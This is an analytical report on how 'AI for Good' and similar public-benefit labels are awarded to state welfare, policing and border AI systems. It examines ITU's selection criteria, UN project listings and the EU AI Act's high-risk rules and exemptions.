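# Public-benefit labels on state AI systems: what they certify and what they leave unexamined

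## What state AI systems are, and what "for good" claims about them mean

A state AI system is software that scores, recognises, predicts or recommends, and that a public body or its contractor uses in dealing with people. Welfare offices use such software to select claims for investigation, police forces use it to search for wanted people and plan patrols, and border agencies use it to check identities. Some of these systems use large neural networks and others use statistical methods that would have been ordinary thirty years ago, but the difference matters little to the people they are used on.

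Governments and UN bodies present many of these systems as serving the public, under names such as "AI for Good", "public safety" or "fraud prevention". A public-benefit label is any official name, category, award or listing that presents a system this way. How much a reader should infer from a label depends on what the software does and what "good" means, neither of which is obvious.

### Scores, matches and predictions

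A risk score is a number that ranks people by the estimated likelihood of some outcome. To build one for welfare fraud, developers take claims that investigators have already checked and fit a model to find which recorded details (household size, say, or changes of address) went along with fraud. The model then scores each new claim, and investigators start with the highest scores. *Data Science as Political Action* (Green, 2018) discusses a version for American courts that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss trial or be arrested again, which some reformers want to use in place of cash bail. These scores reflect how similar people turned out in the past and aren't evidence of what the person being scored did.

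Face-matching software converts a photograph of a face into a list of numbers. It compares that list with the lists for stored photographs and reports a match when two lists are closer than a threshold the operator has chosen. A passport gate makes one comparison, between the traveller and the photo in the passport. A street camera that uses a watchlist compares every passer-by with everyone on the watchlist, so it has far more chances to make an error.

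Police often use predictive software to forecast where crime will happen. Berendt (2018), in *AI for the Common Good?!*, describes how forecasts for drug patrols can reinforce themselves. If past records show many arrests in one district, the software recommends patrols there. More patrols lead to more arrests, which are added to the records, and the software recommends the same district again. Drug use may be just as common in another district where no officer is present to record it.

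All three produce false positives, meaning people whom a system wrongly flags or matches. Suppose 100,000 people walk past a police camera in a day and ten of them are on the watchlist. The software recognises nine of the ten, and wrongly matches one in every thousand of the others. Officers get 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. The software wrongly matches 0.1% of the people not on the watchlist, but about 92% of its alerts are wrong. Both figures are accurate, and an agency that wants to advertise the system will quote the 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to fraud or any other behaviour that is rare among the people a system checks.

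### How a system comes by its label

Some labels are awards or listings by a UN body. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, runs a platform and yearly summit called AI for Good and selects projects under its own rules. It judges them by the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN member states adopted in 2015, from ending poverty to protecting life on land. In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) list similar initiatives, including the SDG AI Compendium and Germany's Civic Coding, and complain that many "for good" projects go into use without anyone evaluating their actual impacts.

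A purpose category in an official document is less visible and probably more common. An agency publishes a list of its systems and gives "public safety" or "prevention of benefit fraud" as the purpose, and nobody outside the agency has to agree. Researchers sort projects in much the same way. *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (Shi, Wang and Fang, 2020) surveys more than a thousand papers and counts public safety among eight domains of social good, next to healthcare and agriculture. *AI for Not Bad* (Moore, 2019) calls this the "domain definition", in which a project counts as good because of the field it works in, whatever it does there.

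Names and slogans are the easiest "for good" claims to make. A city can call its camera network "Safe City" the day it signs the contract. Moore found "AI for social good" or a close variant on the websites of Google, Facebook, IBM, Intel and Microsoft, and similar language in government programmes in India, the United States and China. More careful wording offers little protection against this. *Interview with Ulrike Klinger and Philipp Hacker* (Züger, 2024) records the two professors' worry that "public interest AI" could itself become a marketing label.

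### One camera system, described three ways

A city might install cameras at its main railway station, with software that matches faces against a list of photographs. The city describes the system by its purpose, finding missing children. An engineer would describe it by its capability, comparing every face in the station with whatever photographs the operator loads. A researcher who spent a year there would describe its effects. For example, the police might have found four children and stopped 300 people by mistake, and fewer people might have come to demonstrations in the square outside.

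All of these descriptions are true of the same software. The operator only has to load a different list to use it on the demonstrators. Lawyers and engineers call this dual use, in the broad sense of being suited to both beneficial and harmful purposes. (In the strict sense, the term means suited to both civilian and military purposes.) Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) mention a similar real system in *Envisioning Communities*. Intel's TrailGuard AI detects poachers in images from wildlife cameras, and those images can potentially identify individual people.

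Public-benefit labels mostly rest on a description of the system's purpose, which officials can write before the system has done anything. Its capabilities can be known just as early, but its effects take time to appear, and someone has to be willing to measure them.

### What "social good" and "public interest" mean

"Social good" is a loosely defined term. Green looked for it in several standard dictionaries and found no entry. The only definition he found, on the financial education website Investopedia, was something that benefits the most people in the largest possible way. Berendt examined how four influential "for good" initiatives describe themselves and found that they identify the good by the field (health, education, transport), by the partner (a government or a charity), or by goals that the UN has agreed. A literature review on the AI Now Institute's website calls the academic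 definitions "broad, aspirational, and hollow".

Bondi and colleagues quote a more careful definition by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others, in which AI for social good means designing, developing and deploying AI systems in ways that either prevent, mitigate or resolve problems harming human life or the natural world, or enable socially preferable or environmentally sustainable developments. Because either is enough, a very wide range of projects qualifies. A stricter version also requires that every system avoid introducing new forms of harm or amplifying existing disparities and inequities.

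Read literally, the added condition rules out almost every fraud score, because almost all of them send investigators to some innocent people. It could also be read as a ban only on harm that outweighs the benefit, but then somebody has to weigh the two. On either reading the definition is about outcomes, so a label awarded at launch can only be a forecast.

The SDGs offer a partial way around the problem, because governments have already agreed on them and their 169 targets. Züger and colleagues note that people often treat them as a stand-in for collective global aims. But some targets are so broad that the makers of a border database or a police camera could truthfully cite them. One is to facilitate orderly, safe, regular and responsible migration, and another is to strengthen national institutions so that they can combat terrorism and crime.

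"Public interest" has a much longer history and no agreed definition either. Rodney Scott, an adviser at New Zealand's Public Service Commission, sorted the theories into six in Public Sector's *Pursuing the public interest* (2020). For state software, they reduce to roughly three. The example used here is an invented fraud score that saves the treasury 50 million euros a year and wrongly cuts off 2,000 families.

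- **The sum of individual interests.** The public interest is whatever most people want, or whatever balance emerges once organised groups have pressed their claims. Millions of taxpayers each gain a little and 2,000 families lose a great deal. Depending on how one adds, the score may well pass.
- **Shared norms.** Here the public interest is a standard by which to judge policies, separate from the tally of wants. The philosopher Virginia Held argued that a policy can't be in the public interest if it conflicts with the minimal values that define the society. If the 2,000 families mostly share one foreign nationality, and equal treatment is among those values, then the savings are beside the point.
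- **The outcome of a fair procedure.** Held also argued that a claim of public interest presupposes some method of deciding between rival claims. Barry Bozeman, a scholar of public administration, combined the two ideas: the public interest is an ideal that people approach through open minds and fair procedures, and that they partly discover on the way. On this view the verdict depends on whether claimants had a say before the agency switched the system on.

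Bondi and colleagues give good reasons to distrust the sum of people's gains and losses. The total leaves out individual rights and how the gains and losses are distributed. It also takes people's preferences as given, although people in bad circumstances may have learned to want little. The political scientist Glendon Schubert objects more radically that "public interest" makes no operational sense and that officials should stop pretending to know it. That seems too strong, since "justice" is just as hard to measure and few people propose to drop it.

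The procedural view is hard to reconcile with labels, though. Bozeman thought that what serves the public interest can change with conditions, even within a single case. Züger and colleagues accordingly treat public interest as a guiding idea, not as a status that an auditor can verify or a badge for right conduct. Their audit method shows how a project's owners proceeded so that other people can argue about it.

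### Whether a vague label can do useful work

Green complains that data scientists skip this argument altogether. He found that, apart from one research group on mechanism design, the fellowships, workshops and company programmes devoted to "social good" had no working definition of it. They relied on rough proxies, assuming that because crime and poverty are bad, anything aimed at them must be good. As a result, the same label covers work meant to make police more accountable and find alternatives to prison, and work that predicts and classifies crimes for police investigators. Green argues that a movement this broad stands for nothing.

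Green's sharpest example comes from the Center for Artificial Intelligence in Society at the University of Southern California. Researchers there motivated a project on "adversarial groups" by discussing terrorist organisations such as ISIS, then turned to street gangs. The project's only publication classified gang crimes in Los Angeles using police gang data that Green calls notoriously biased. He argues that this is a severe harm to residents who live with gang policing.

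He also shows that people can respond to the same grievance with opposed projects. Pretrial risk scores and the abolition of pretrial detention are both responses to the injustice of cash bail. Risk scores change how courts choose whom to detain but leave detention in place, and more than 100 advocacy groups publicly opposed them in July 2018. Measuring the scores' accuracy can't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether pretrial detention should exist.

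Green was writing about data scientists, who have no mandate from anyone. A welfare ministry does have one, because parliament has made fraud an offence and told the ministry to prevent it. A state label is therefore slightly less empty than an academic one. But the mandate establishes only that fraud is bad. It leaves open whether this way of catching it is good, and on that question the ministry relies on the proxy just as the data scientists did.

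Berendt turns the complaint into questions that anyone can put to a project:

1. What is the problem, and is it the kind of problem that a technical solution can fix?
2. Who defines it?
3. What is the role of knowledge, both the knowledge that goes into the system and the knowledge that comes out?
4. What are the important side effects and dynamics?

Her running example is drugs. "The drug problem" might be that people use drugs, sell them, commit crimes to pay for them, or die from them. Focusing on the sellers leads to patrol software, while focusing on the deaths may lead to a project in which software plays only a small part. One team of researchers used data analysis to show how often people died of overdoses soon after leaving prison, handed out emergency kits with an antidote, and then showed that deaths fell significantly.

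She then checked whether people who do "AI for good" ask such questions, by reading 99 contributions to four conferences, including the ITU's summit. The vast majority worked with one social goal and one computational goal, and discussed no alternative. Most took their definition of the problem from the partner organisation, such as a city council or a health agency, which usually also supplied the data. Only one described an explicit process for involving several affected groups in defining the problem. The survey was exploratory, and 56 of the 99 items came from the summit, mostly as slides with little detail on method, so some contributors may have considered these questions without the slides showing it. The finding about partners still matters for state systems, where the partner is the agency that wants the tool.

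Moore proposes that practitioners say "AI for not bad" unless they define good and show that the project meets that definition after accounting for its downsides, including energy use, the labour of the people who annotate data, and later misuse of that data. His counterexample to defining good by domain is a 2019 deal between the UN's World Food Programme and Palantir, a data company that also builds crime-prediction systems for government clients. Feeding people is about as clearly good a domain as any, yet the deal drew an open letter of protest from the Responsible Data community. "Not bad" needs a threshold as much as "good" does, but it shifts the burden of proof, because a reader who sees it will ask about the harms first.

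Shi and colleagues defend the vagueness of "social good". They argue that AI has no agreed definition either, that the field grew partly because it was loosely defined, and that a loose idea of social good could likewise draw in more researchers. Their survey includes 18 papers from 2008 and 246 from 2019, and the successes they cite include software that guides the replacement of city water pipes and a project that spread HIV-prevention information among homeless young people. A shared aim can also make work easier to find. For example, HIIG, the Berlin institute behind *Artificial intelligence with purpose* (2025), has compiled a dataset of projects that put social value ahead of profit. In *Stepping back from Data and AI for Good*, Aula and Bowles observe that such initiatives promote and organise efforts on societal problems, and also influence what people believe data and AI techniques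 can do.

This defence seems right for research but much weaker for deployment. A vague aim does little harm when it leads a graduate student to work on water pipes, because nobody is bound by the resulting paper. Once an agency uses the system, the people being scored usually can't opt out, and the agency may use the same vague aim to justify interfering with their rights.

### The rights at stake

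Human rights treaties don't protect every right in the same way, and the difference determines how much a claim of public benefit can justify.

- **Privacy and data protection.** A state may limit these if it has a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and if the interference is necessary for that aim and not excessive. Freedom of expression and of assembly work the same way.
- **Equal treatment.** A state may treat people differently where it has an objective and reasonable justification. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a difference resting decisively on ethnic origin can't have one.
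- **Social security.** States may set conditions and stop payments, but only by law and without hollowing out the right.
- **Liberty and fair process.** Police may detain people only on grounds that the law lays down. What a fair hearing involves varies with the case, but a state may not trade the fairness itself for efficiency.
- **Asylum.** States may regulate how people apply. Under the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN Convention against Torture, they may never send anyone to a place where that person faces a real risk of torture.
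- **Freedom from torture, inhuman treatment and slavery.** No exception exists, even in war.

If a right allows no exceptions, a system's public benefit is legally irrelevant, however large. The benefit does count when a state may limit the right, but a "for good" label concerns only whether the aim is legitimate. Berendt points out that the law on personal data also requires necessity and data minimisation, meaning that an agency should collect no more data than the task needs. Most hard cases will depend on those requirements, because nearly everyone accepts that catching fraudsters or finding missing children is a legitimate aim.

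The thesis to test on welfare, policing and border systems is that a public-benefit label establishes little more than what a system's sponsors say it is for, and that it can draw attention away from dual use and harm to people's rights.

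## How UN platforms select projects as "AI for Good"

A ministry has an obvious interest in describing its own fraud score as "fraud prevention". A label from a UN body seems more credible because someone outside the agency has read an application and chosen it over others. Its credibility still depends on what that reviewer had to look for.

ITU calls AI for Good the leading UN platform on AI, and in practice it is a set of competitions around a summit. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026), a letter to member states, invited entries for an art contest, a film festival, a start-up competition, the Impact Awards and Innovate for Impact. All led up to the summit of 7 to 10 July in Geneva, which ITU organised with 53 UN agencies and co-convened with the Swiss government. Innovate for Impact matters most here because it produces long lists of projects. Since 2024 it has collected "use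 cases", short write-ups of an AI application and its link to the SDGs. ITU publishes the ones it selects in a yearly report and gives prizes to a few.

### The 2024 marking scheme

Anyone from an ITU member country, including companies and government bodies, could enter in 2024. Entrants didn't need a working system, and ITU told them they didn't have to pursue the project in any form. They did have to submit a standard write-up covering the problem, the solution, the data, the relevant SDGs with a justification, plans for future work and a list of requirements. The write-up also included a sequence diagram, which shows what messages the parts of a system send each other and in what order.

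ITU marked each write-up on five criteria. The right-hand column below imagines an entry from a company that sells face-matching cameras to a city.

| Criterion | Weight | How the camera company could earn full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Are the answers clear and complete? | 10% | It fills in every field |
| Is the link to the SDGs correctly justified? | 10% | It cites the goal on safe cities and the target on combating terrorism and crime |
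| Would AI in this use case accelerate the SDGs? | 30% | Software searches video much faster than officers can |
| Is future work clearly outlined, and does the proposal fit ITU's scope? | 20% | It plans to add two more cities, and the cameras send their video over 5G |
| Is the sequence diagram clear, and does it map to ITU standards or have the potential to become one? | 30% | Camera, server, watchlist, alert to the nearest officer, all in a format other vendors could adopt |

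The scores of 10, 10, 30, 20 and 30 add up to 100, so the cameras can get full marks without the company having to say who is on the watchlist, how often the software picks out the wrong person, or what happens to that person next. A rival that had measured its false positives and consulted residents would earn no extra points.

The weights make more sense given that ITU writes technical standards for telecommunications, and its standardisation bureau runs the programme partly to find material for new ones. The sequence diagram therefore counts three times as much as the justification of the SDG link, and 60 of the 100 points have nothing to do with the SDGs. These weights seem sensible for collecting ideas for standards but odd for deciding which projects do good.

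Because SDG 16 covers justice and accountable institutions, a judge could decide that a camera network leading to wrongful arrests sets that goal back, and give it no points for acceleration. The entry would then score 70. But the judge would have to think of this unprompted and guess at the harm, because the write-up has no heading for harms.

Separately from the scoring, ITU barred submissions that were illegal under national or international law or that would "otherwise violate the legal rights of third parties", including privacy. Read broadly, the rule could exclude any system that unlawfully invades people's privacy, and the bar would be fairly high because international law includes human rights treaties. But it could also cover only the text and pictures that an entrant uploads. I think the drafters more likely meant this narrower reading, since the rule appears under the heading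 "IPR Matters" (intellectual property rights), beside bans on defamation and harassment.

ITU left compliance to the entrants. They also had to agree to hold ITU harmless against any claims arising from their entries, including claims for negligence and harm to people.

Seizo Onoe, who directs the standardisation bureau, addresses these concerns in the foreword to ITU's *AI for Good-Innovate for Impact Final Report 2024* (2024). He writes that it is vital to consider AI's ethical and societal implications carefully, and that the selected use cases show potential to uphold fairness, transparency and inclusivity, although none of the five criteria measured these qualities.

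### Who chooses, and how many get in

In 2024 ITU credited the final collection to its own team, 14 "AI scholars" and the people who wrote the use cases. The scholars were mostly students and researchers, and ITU had recommended that they come from science and engineering. For 2025 it added a Technical Advisory Committee of 32 people, whose fields include ethics and the social sciences as well as AI research. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* (2025) lists reviewing submissions and promoting responsible AI among the committee's tasks. This is an improvement, because an ethics specialist may well notice what the marking scheme leaves out.

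It is unclear whether the marking scheme changed. ITU described the 2025 criteria in the same words as the year before, including the remark that each has "an assigned percentage", but gave no percentages, so the 2024 weights may not apply to later years. If they do, a committee member who objects to a system on rights grounds has nowhere on the score sheet to record the objection.

The numbers have changed a great deal:

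- **2024:** 219 submissions from 38 countries, of which ITU selected 53, or 24%.
- **2025:** 234 submissions from 32 countries, of which ITU put 160 into its July report, or 68%.
- **2026:** 267 entries in the interim report, more than in the two previous years together. (One project, on explaining public budgets, appears under two different tracks.)

Submissions rose by 7% between 2024 and 2025, while selections tripled. Entries may have improved, but it's hard to believe they improved that much in a year. ITU described the 2025 list as an interim collection that it would keep refining with the authors, so it may have moved some of the filtering to a later stage. In any case, a place on the list was much less of a distinction in 2025 than in 2024.

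China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has supported the programme from the start. The 2024 entrants licensed their submissions to both the ministry and ITU. ITU thanked the ministry again in 2025 for its "generous support", and the ministry took part in the opening ceremony of the 2026 workshop. It also regulates China's telecoms operators, some of which submit use cases. ITU's accounts of the selection do not describe the ministry as having a role in judging, and sponsorship alone is poor evidence of influence. But someone who sees a Chinese operator's product on a UN list would probably want to know that the operator's regulator helped pay for the list.

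### China Mobile's "Video Brain"

Use case 52 in the 2024 report is the "Computer Network Fusion Video Brain", from the state-owned operator China Mobile. ITU's published entry starts with ordinary engineering problems. Organisations with many cameras rely on people who can't keep up with the footage. Sending all the video to one central computer uses a lot of bandwidth, and monitoring software raises many false alarms that people then have to check.

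In China Mobile's design, computers in each city, close to the cameras, decode the video and run small models that look for particular objects or events. A large model in the cloud then rechecks the flagged scenes, such as possible fires or illegal discharges. Generative AI produces additional training images where real examples are scarce. China Mobile says the design reduces bandwidth use by 60%. It also writes that the design increases delay by 30%, presumably a slip for "reduces". It says that rechecking has "greatly improved" accuracy in the flagged scenes, but gives no figure.

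The platform offers more than 50,000 algorithms for analysing video. China Mobile has used it to watch for forest fires, protect water resources and supervise farmland, which few people would object to. The company puts the economic benefit at more than 30 million yuan.

ITU's entry is inconsistent about whether the project has expanded from forests into public safety. It lists "urban management and public safety" under future work, but on the page before, it reports that the project "has landed" in those same fields. Either way, China Mobile advertises that customers can quickly reuse the product's capabilities from one kind of scene to another, which makes function creep (the spread of a system from its declared purpose to others) close to a selling point.

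The entry claims three SDGs: health, industry and infrastructure, and sustainable cities. Its justification describes the computing architecture, the number of algorithms, the forest, water and farmland uses, and the money, but never mentions health. The judges let this text into the report unchanged, whatever mark they gave it for "correctly justified".

China Mobile addressed permission in the list of requirements. To obtain surveillance video from public areas, it "must obtain the authorization of both the government and administrators". In a note, the company suggests an informed consent form that sets out the purpose, scope and confidentiality of the data collection. People normally sign such a form to consent to what will happen to them, but here the government and the administrators sign it on behalf of everyone who walks past. If the platform moves into public safety, the government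 that gives permission may also be the customer.

None of this shows that the Video Brain has harmed anyone. The entry describes a pilot on China Mobile's internal network and does not cover how any police force has used the system. The judges also had no account of police use when they selected it.

### Security and policing in the later lists

The 2025 report includes a similar platform in its 5G category, with Nanjing University of Posts and Telecommunications as a partner. ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact* describes a library of 47 image and video algorithms for four scenarios: traffic vehicles, "security personnel", workplace safety and urban-rural management. "Security personnel" could mean software that helps guards, or be a loose translation of "personnel security", since the claimed benefits include detecting "personnel intrusion" on roads.

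The platform also has language models for "social governance", including one for "grassroots governance" that handles images as well as text. According to the entry, "gridders", probably the local wardens whom Chinese cities assign to small blocks of a neighbourhood, take pictures that a model then recognises. A telephone service answers citizens' questions, filters sensitive information and refuses "inappropriate" questions. The entry lists the benefits as safer roads, earlier detection of smoke and dumped rubbish, and more effective social governance.

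Much of this is useful. A model that spots smoke over a housing estate could save lives. But the list of benefits also includes detecting "anomalous" events in video, with no definition of the term. A fight and a small demonstration might both qualify. Reviewers could have found out which events count by asking for the list of 47 algorithms.

For 2026, the contents list of ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Interim Report 2026* (2026) includes these titles:

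- "Smart Police" AI Anti-Fraud Agent
- Empowering Social Regulation Through LLM Voice Agent
- AI-Powered Prediction of Tax Underreporting for Proactive Compliance Monitoring

The names of these projects are not enough to condemn them. An anti-fraud agent for the police might phone pensioners to warn them about scams, or it might score people as suspects. A voice agent for "social regulation" might remind restaurants to renew their licences. Predicting who underreports tax sounds most like the fraud scores that welfare offices use, but its effect on people depends on whether a high score leads to, for example, a polite letter or a frozen account. The titles do show that the list includes tools for policing and enforcement. The police agent and the voice agent are both in the track "Generative AI for Creativity".

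### The Impact Awards do judge ethics

ITU does have an ethics criterion for another prize, the AI for Good Impact Awards. These awards have three categories (people, planet and prosperity), and government bodies can enter. The awards page lists the criteria as innovation, impact, contribution to global challenges, sustainability and ethical considerations. Under the last, a solution must follow ethical principles, "including transparency, respect for privacy, and accountability", from design through to everyday use. The impact criterion is also stricter, since it requires measurable benefits, whereas Innovate for Impact accepted ideas that nobody had built.

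The panel for the 2027 edition includes Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, and earlier panels included executives from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Lenovo. The 2025 winners in the three categories were a maternal health company, a fisheries organisation and a service that advises smallholder farmers. None of them sells software for policing or welfare checks.

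The ethics criterion doesn't name equal treatment among its principles, although the word "including" leaves room for it. The published timetable has no step for consulting people affected by a system. Still, if the camera company from the table entered, it would have to write something about privacy, and a judge could mark it down for a bad answer.

The bigger limitation is how few projects go through this process. Pizzuto, writing on AI for Good's own site, reports that the 2026 awards drew close to 300 applications. With one winner in each category, about 1% of entrants won. So ITU applies its explicit ethics test to a competition that honours a handful of projects a year, while the programme that lists hundreds had no such test in the one marking scheme it published.

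A third ITU collection resembles Innovate for Impact more than the awards. It catalogues more than 50 use cases for "citiverse" projects, meaning city services that combine AI with virtual models of the city. ITU's *Reports and Publications* page lists the criteria as sustainability goals, scalability, impact, feasibility, maturity horizon and implementation risk. One volume, on public safety, includes tools for crime prevention and investigation. "Implementation risk" might include the risk to residents, but in project management it usually means the risk that the project fails.

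### The UN's directory of its own AI projects

UN agencies also list their own work, and they don't compete for a place on these lists. *UN Activities on AI Report 2024*, a summary by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, gives 406 projects for 2023 and 729 for 2024. Agencies linked 84% of the projects, about 610, to specific SDGs. That percentage measures how agencies describe their projects rather than the projects themselves.

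Entries in ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024) follow a template with three headings: a description of the agency's AI activities, the related SDGs, and relevant links. The template has no heading for risks or rights, even in the entries for the International Monetary Fund, the International Organization for Migration, and the UN's own human rights office. Agencies can discuss safeguards in their descriptions, but the template doesn't prompt them to. ITU's catalogue entry for *UN Activities on AI Report 2024* (2024) nonetheless describes the whole collection as a compendium of "AIforGood use cases, projects and initiatives". A project therefore gets the "AI for Good" label when a UN agency reports it.

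The UN AI Resource Hub, an online directory, followed on 15 December 2025. ITU's *UN working group launches new AI resource hub* reports that it lists over 750 initiatives from more than 50 UN bodies, sorted by a standard taxonomy so that countries can find what suits their social and economic priorities. Staff add and update their own entries, and according to the United Nations' *UN AI Resource Hub*, they need only an official UN email address to start. Each agency also has a contact person for its entries. The United Nations says the hub is meant to improve coordination and reduce duplication. Self-reporting works well enough for those aims, and becomes a problem only when someone cites an entry as evidence that a project is good.

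ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) includes a warning that, without common principles and oversight, UN agencies risk duplicating efforts or reinforcing divides. In March 2026, ITU's secretary-general reported to its Council on a review of more than 100 of the agency's own AI activities. The review used risk level as one criterion and considered whether to expand, maintain or end each activity. It was tougher than the 2024 assessment of outside entrants, whose marking scheme had no criterion for risk.

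### In defence of the platforms

ITU can reply that this criticism misunderstands the purpose of Innovate for Impact, which it set up to share knowledge, especially with countries that have little AI expertise. The 2024 report lists experience sharing and mentoring among its main aims, and its scholars came from countries such as Tanzania, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Rwanda. A health ministry that wants a chatbot in Khmer can learn a lot from one that Cambodian engineers have already designed. ITU also planned to assess the impact of the use cases after publication, through case studies, user surveys and performance metrics.

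Publication also helps critics. Without ITU's report, few people outside China would know that China Mobile planned to extend its camera system from forests to the city, or whose authorisation it thought it needed. With strict rights criteria, ITU might have left the Video Brain out, and the public would have learned less.

This argument works well for a library but less well for an event where ITU also chooses who speaks. If the platform is justified because it lets people share what they know, it must also let them share what they know about harm.

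The 2025 summit did include general moral appeals. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that a message on behalf of Pope Leo XIV urged participants to "seek ethical clarity" and to establish coordinated governance of AI.

ITU can also point to its disclaimers, which probably protect it legally but are less useful as a guide for readers. The 2024 report states that mentioning a company or product does not imply endorsement "in preference to others of a similar nature that are not mentioned", and the 2025 disclaimer extends this to countries and initiatives. The wording is mainly about favouring one supplier over its competitors, and other ITU and UN material suggests endorsement. ITU's *Innovate for Impact* (2026) announced the 2026 workshop under the title "The Winning AI Use Cases", with an awards ceremony for "outstanding AI applications for global good". UN DESA's *Harnessing the Power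 of AI to Advance Social Progress* (2025) describes the report of 160 use cases as a key outcome of a summit that proved "AI can truly serve humanity", and few of its readers will have seen the disclaimer.

The best defence of these selections is the projects on the lists. Healthcare was the most prominent domain in 2024, and most of the projects ITU publishes are uncontroversial. Health, farming and disaster projects do not make up a majority, though. In ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact Report 2025* (2025), which had 160 use cases in its July edition, more than 100 fall outside the health, climate and farming categories, in fields such as 5G, manufacturing and finance. Those other fields also include sign-language interpretation, autonomous wheelchairs and a legal assistant for displaced and stateless people. Systems that watch or police the public are a small minority however they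 are counted.

So a marking scheme that leaves out rights does little harm for most entries. Another 2025 use case, a smartphone attachment that helps health workers in Ghana spot malaria parasites, needs good evidence of accuracy far more than an analysis of surveillance. The omission matters for the few entries in which a state acts on people who haven't asked for it, and those entries appear on the same list as the malaria test and share its reputation.

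## How governments classify and list their own AI systems

The ITU groups projects by their intended benefit, whereas regulators in the EU and the United States start from the harm a system could do. Under the ITU's approach, a ministry's fraud score is "fraud prevention", but under the regulators' approach it is software that can delay a family's rent money, whatever its name.

The sponsor still has a lot of influence over a system's official category, because the category starts from the sponsor's own description. EU law classifies a system by the use its provider intends, and US agencies classify their own systems.

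US agencies classify each entry in the federal inventory of AI uses by both topic and impact level. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts the 2025 entries from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Two of its agencies, Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement, filed 78 uses under law enforcement. The department as a whole rated only 35 of its law enforcement uses "high-impact", the rating that brings extra duties.

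### How the EU AI Act sorts a system

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. To place a system, a lawyer would ask four questions in order:

1. **Does the Act apply?** It doesn't cover systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.
2. **Is the use banned?** The list of bans is short and includes social scoring and some police uses of facial recognition.
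3. **Is the system high-risk?** It is if it works as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.
4. **Does it talk to people or generate content?** If so, someone has to disclose that it is AI.

The Act sets almost no requirements for a system that gets through all four. A high-risk system needs risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight and accuracy tests. Public bodies that use one must also assess its impact on fundamental rights.

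Three areas of Annex III cover most of the software that states use on people:

- **Public benefits.** The wording, which Springlex reproduces, covers systems that authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.
- **Law enforcement.** Statewatch's *Annex I* lists lie detectors, tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, estimates of who will become a victim or reoffend, and profiling during investigations.
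- **Migration, asylum and border control.** The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page counts four uses. They are lie detectors, scores for the risk a traveller poses, help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications, and software that recognises people, except for checks of travel documents.

A passport gate is therefore probably not on the list, but a border camera that searches a database for a traveller's face is.

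Annex III of the EU AI Act mostly lists systems regardless of how worthy their aims are. The one exception is its entry on credit scores, which excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A bank can therefore keep a system out of that entry by showing that its purpose is to catch fraud. The entry on public benefits has no such exclusion, so a welfare office can't exempt a system from it by describing its purpose as fraud prevention.

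The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which gives examples to accompany its draft guidelines, classes software that flags benefit applications for further investigation as high-risk, even when a human case handler then takes over. The Commission reasons that a flag determines which applications face scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. It does not class software as high-risk if it only works out which office should handle an application. A fraud filter that picks claims by evaluating the claimant does more than this, even if the agency describes it as a tool that sends "complex" claims to a specialist team.

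### Ways out of the high-risk duties

The national-security exclusion is the broadest exemption, because the EU AI Act doesn't apply at all to a system that qualifies. Under *Article 2* (Mishcon de Reya), the exclusion covers systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes by any type of entity, so it can also cover private contractors. *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) justifies it on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and that public international law already applies to defence.

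The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. If a city's cameras help an intelligence service look for terrorists and the police look for pickpockets, the Act applies. But someone has to notice the police use. The agency is the first to decide that a system's purpose is national security, and excluded systems don't appear in the EU's register. Verfassungsblog notes that national security is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. The EU's Court of Justice has held in data retention cases that a government can't escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but that helps only if a case gets to court.

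A provider can also decide that its own system isn't high-risk, although its use appears in Annex III. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, the system must pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
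- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Commission's examples of exempt software include tools that translate benefit applications and tools that summarise medical reports for a case handler who must also check the reports. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate something about them, as nearly every risk score does. Self-exemption is therefore less of a loophole for risk scores than it looks, and matters more for the software used around them. Someone can also lose a benefit if a summary leaves out a diagnosis and a hurried case handler does not read the original report.

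The provider has to write down its reasoning and register the system before use. Under the original Act, the register entry included a short summary of the grounds, according to Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems*. Legislators deleted that field in July 2026, together with the list of countries where the system is in use. Readers of the register will now learn which condition the provider relied on but not why it thinks the condition applies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) calls the shorter entry more proportionate and notes that national authorities can still ask for the full assessment. The outcome was a compromise, since the Commission had originally proposed dropping registration for these systems.

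The register itself has a closed section. The public can search most of it, but police, migration and border systems go into a part that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. The European Commission's *Article 49* page shows that the closed entries are also shorter. Combined with the field list on the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page, the rule leaves out:

- the description of the data a system uses and how it works;
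- the summaries of the impact assessments;
- the condition a provider relied on, if it exempted its own system.

Even regulators with access to the section will find a police system's name and purpose but no account of how it works. They can ask for more information, but they first have to know that it is worth asking.

### When the EU duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending regulation that deleted the summary field, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products. The legislators' reasons were that the technical standards were late, that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities, and that compliance without either would cost too much.

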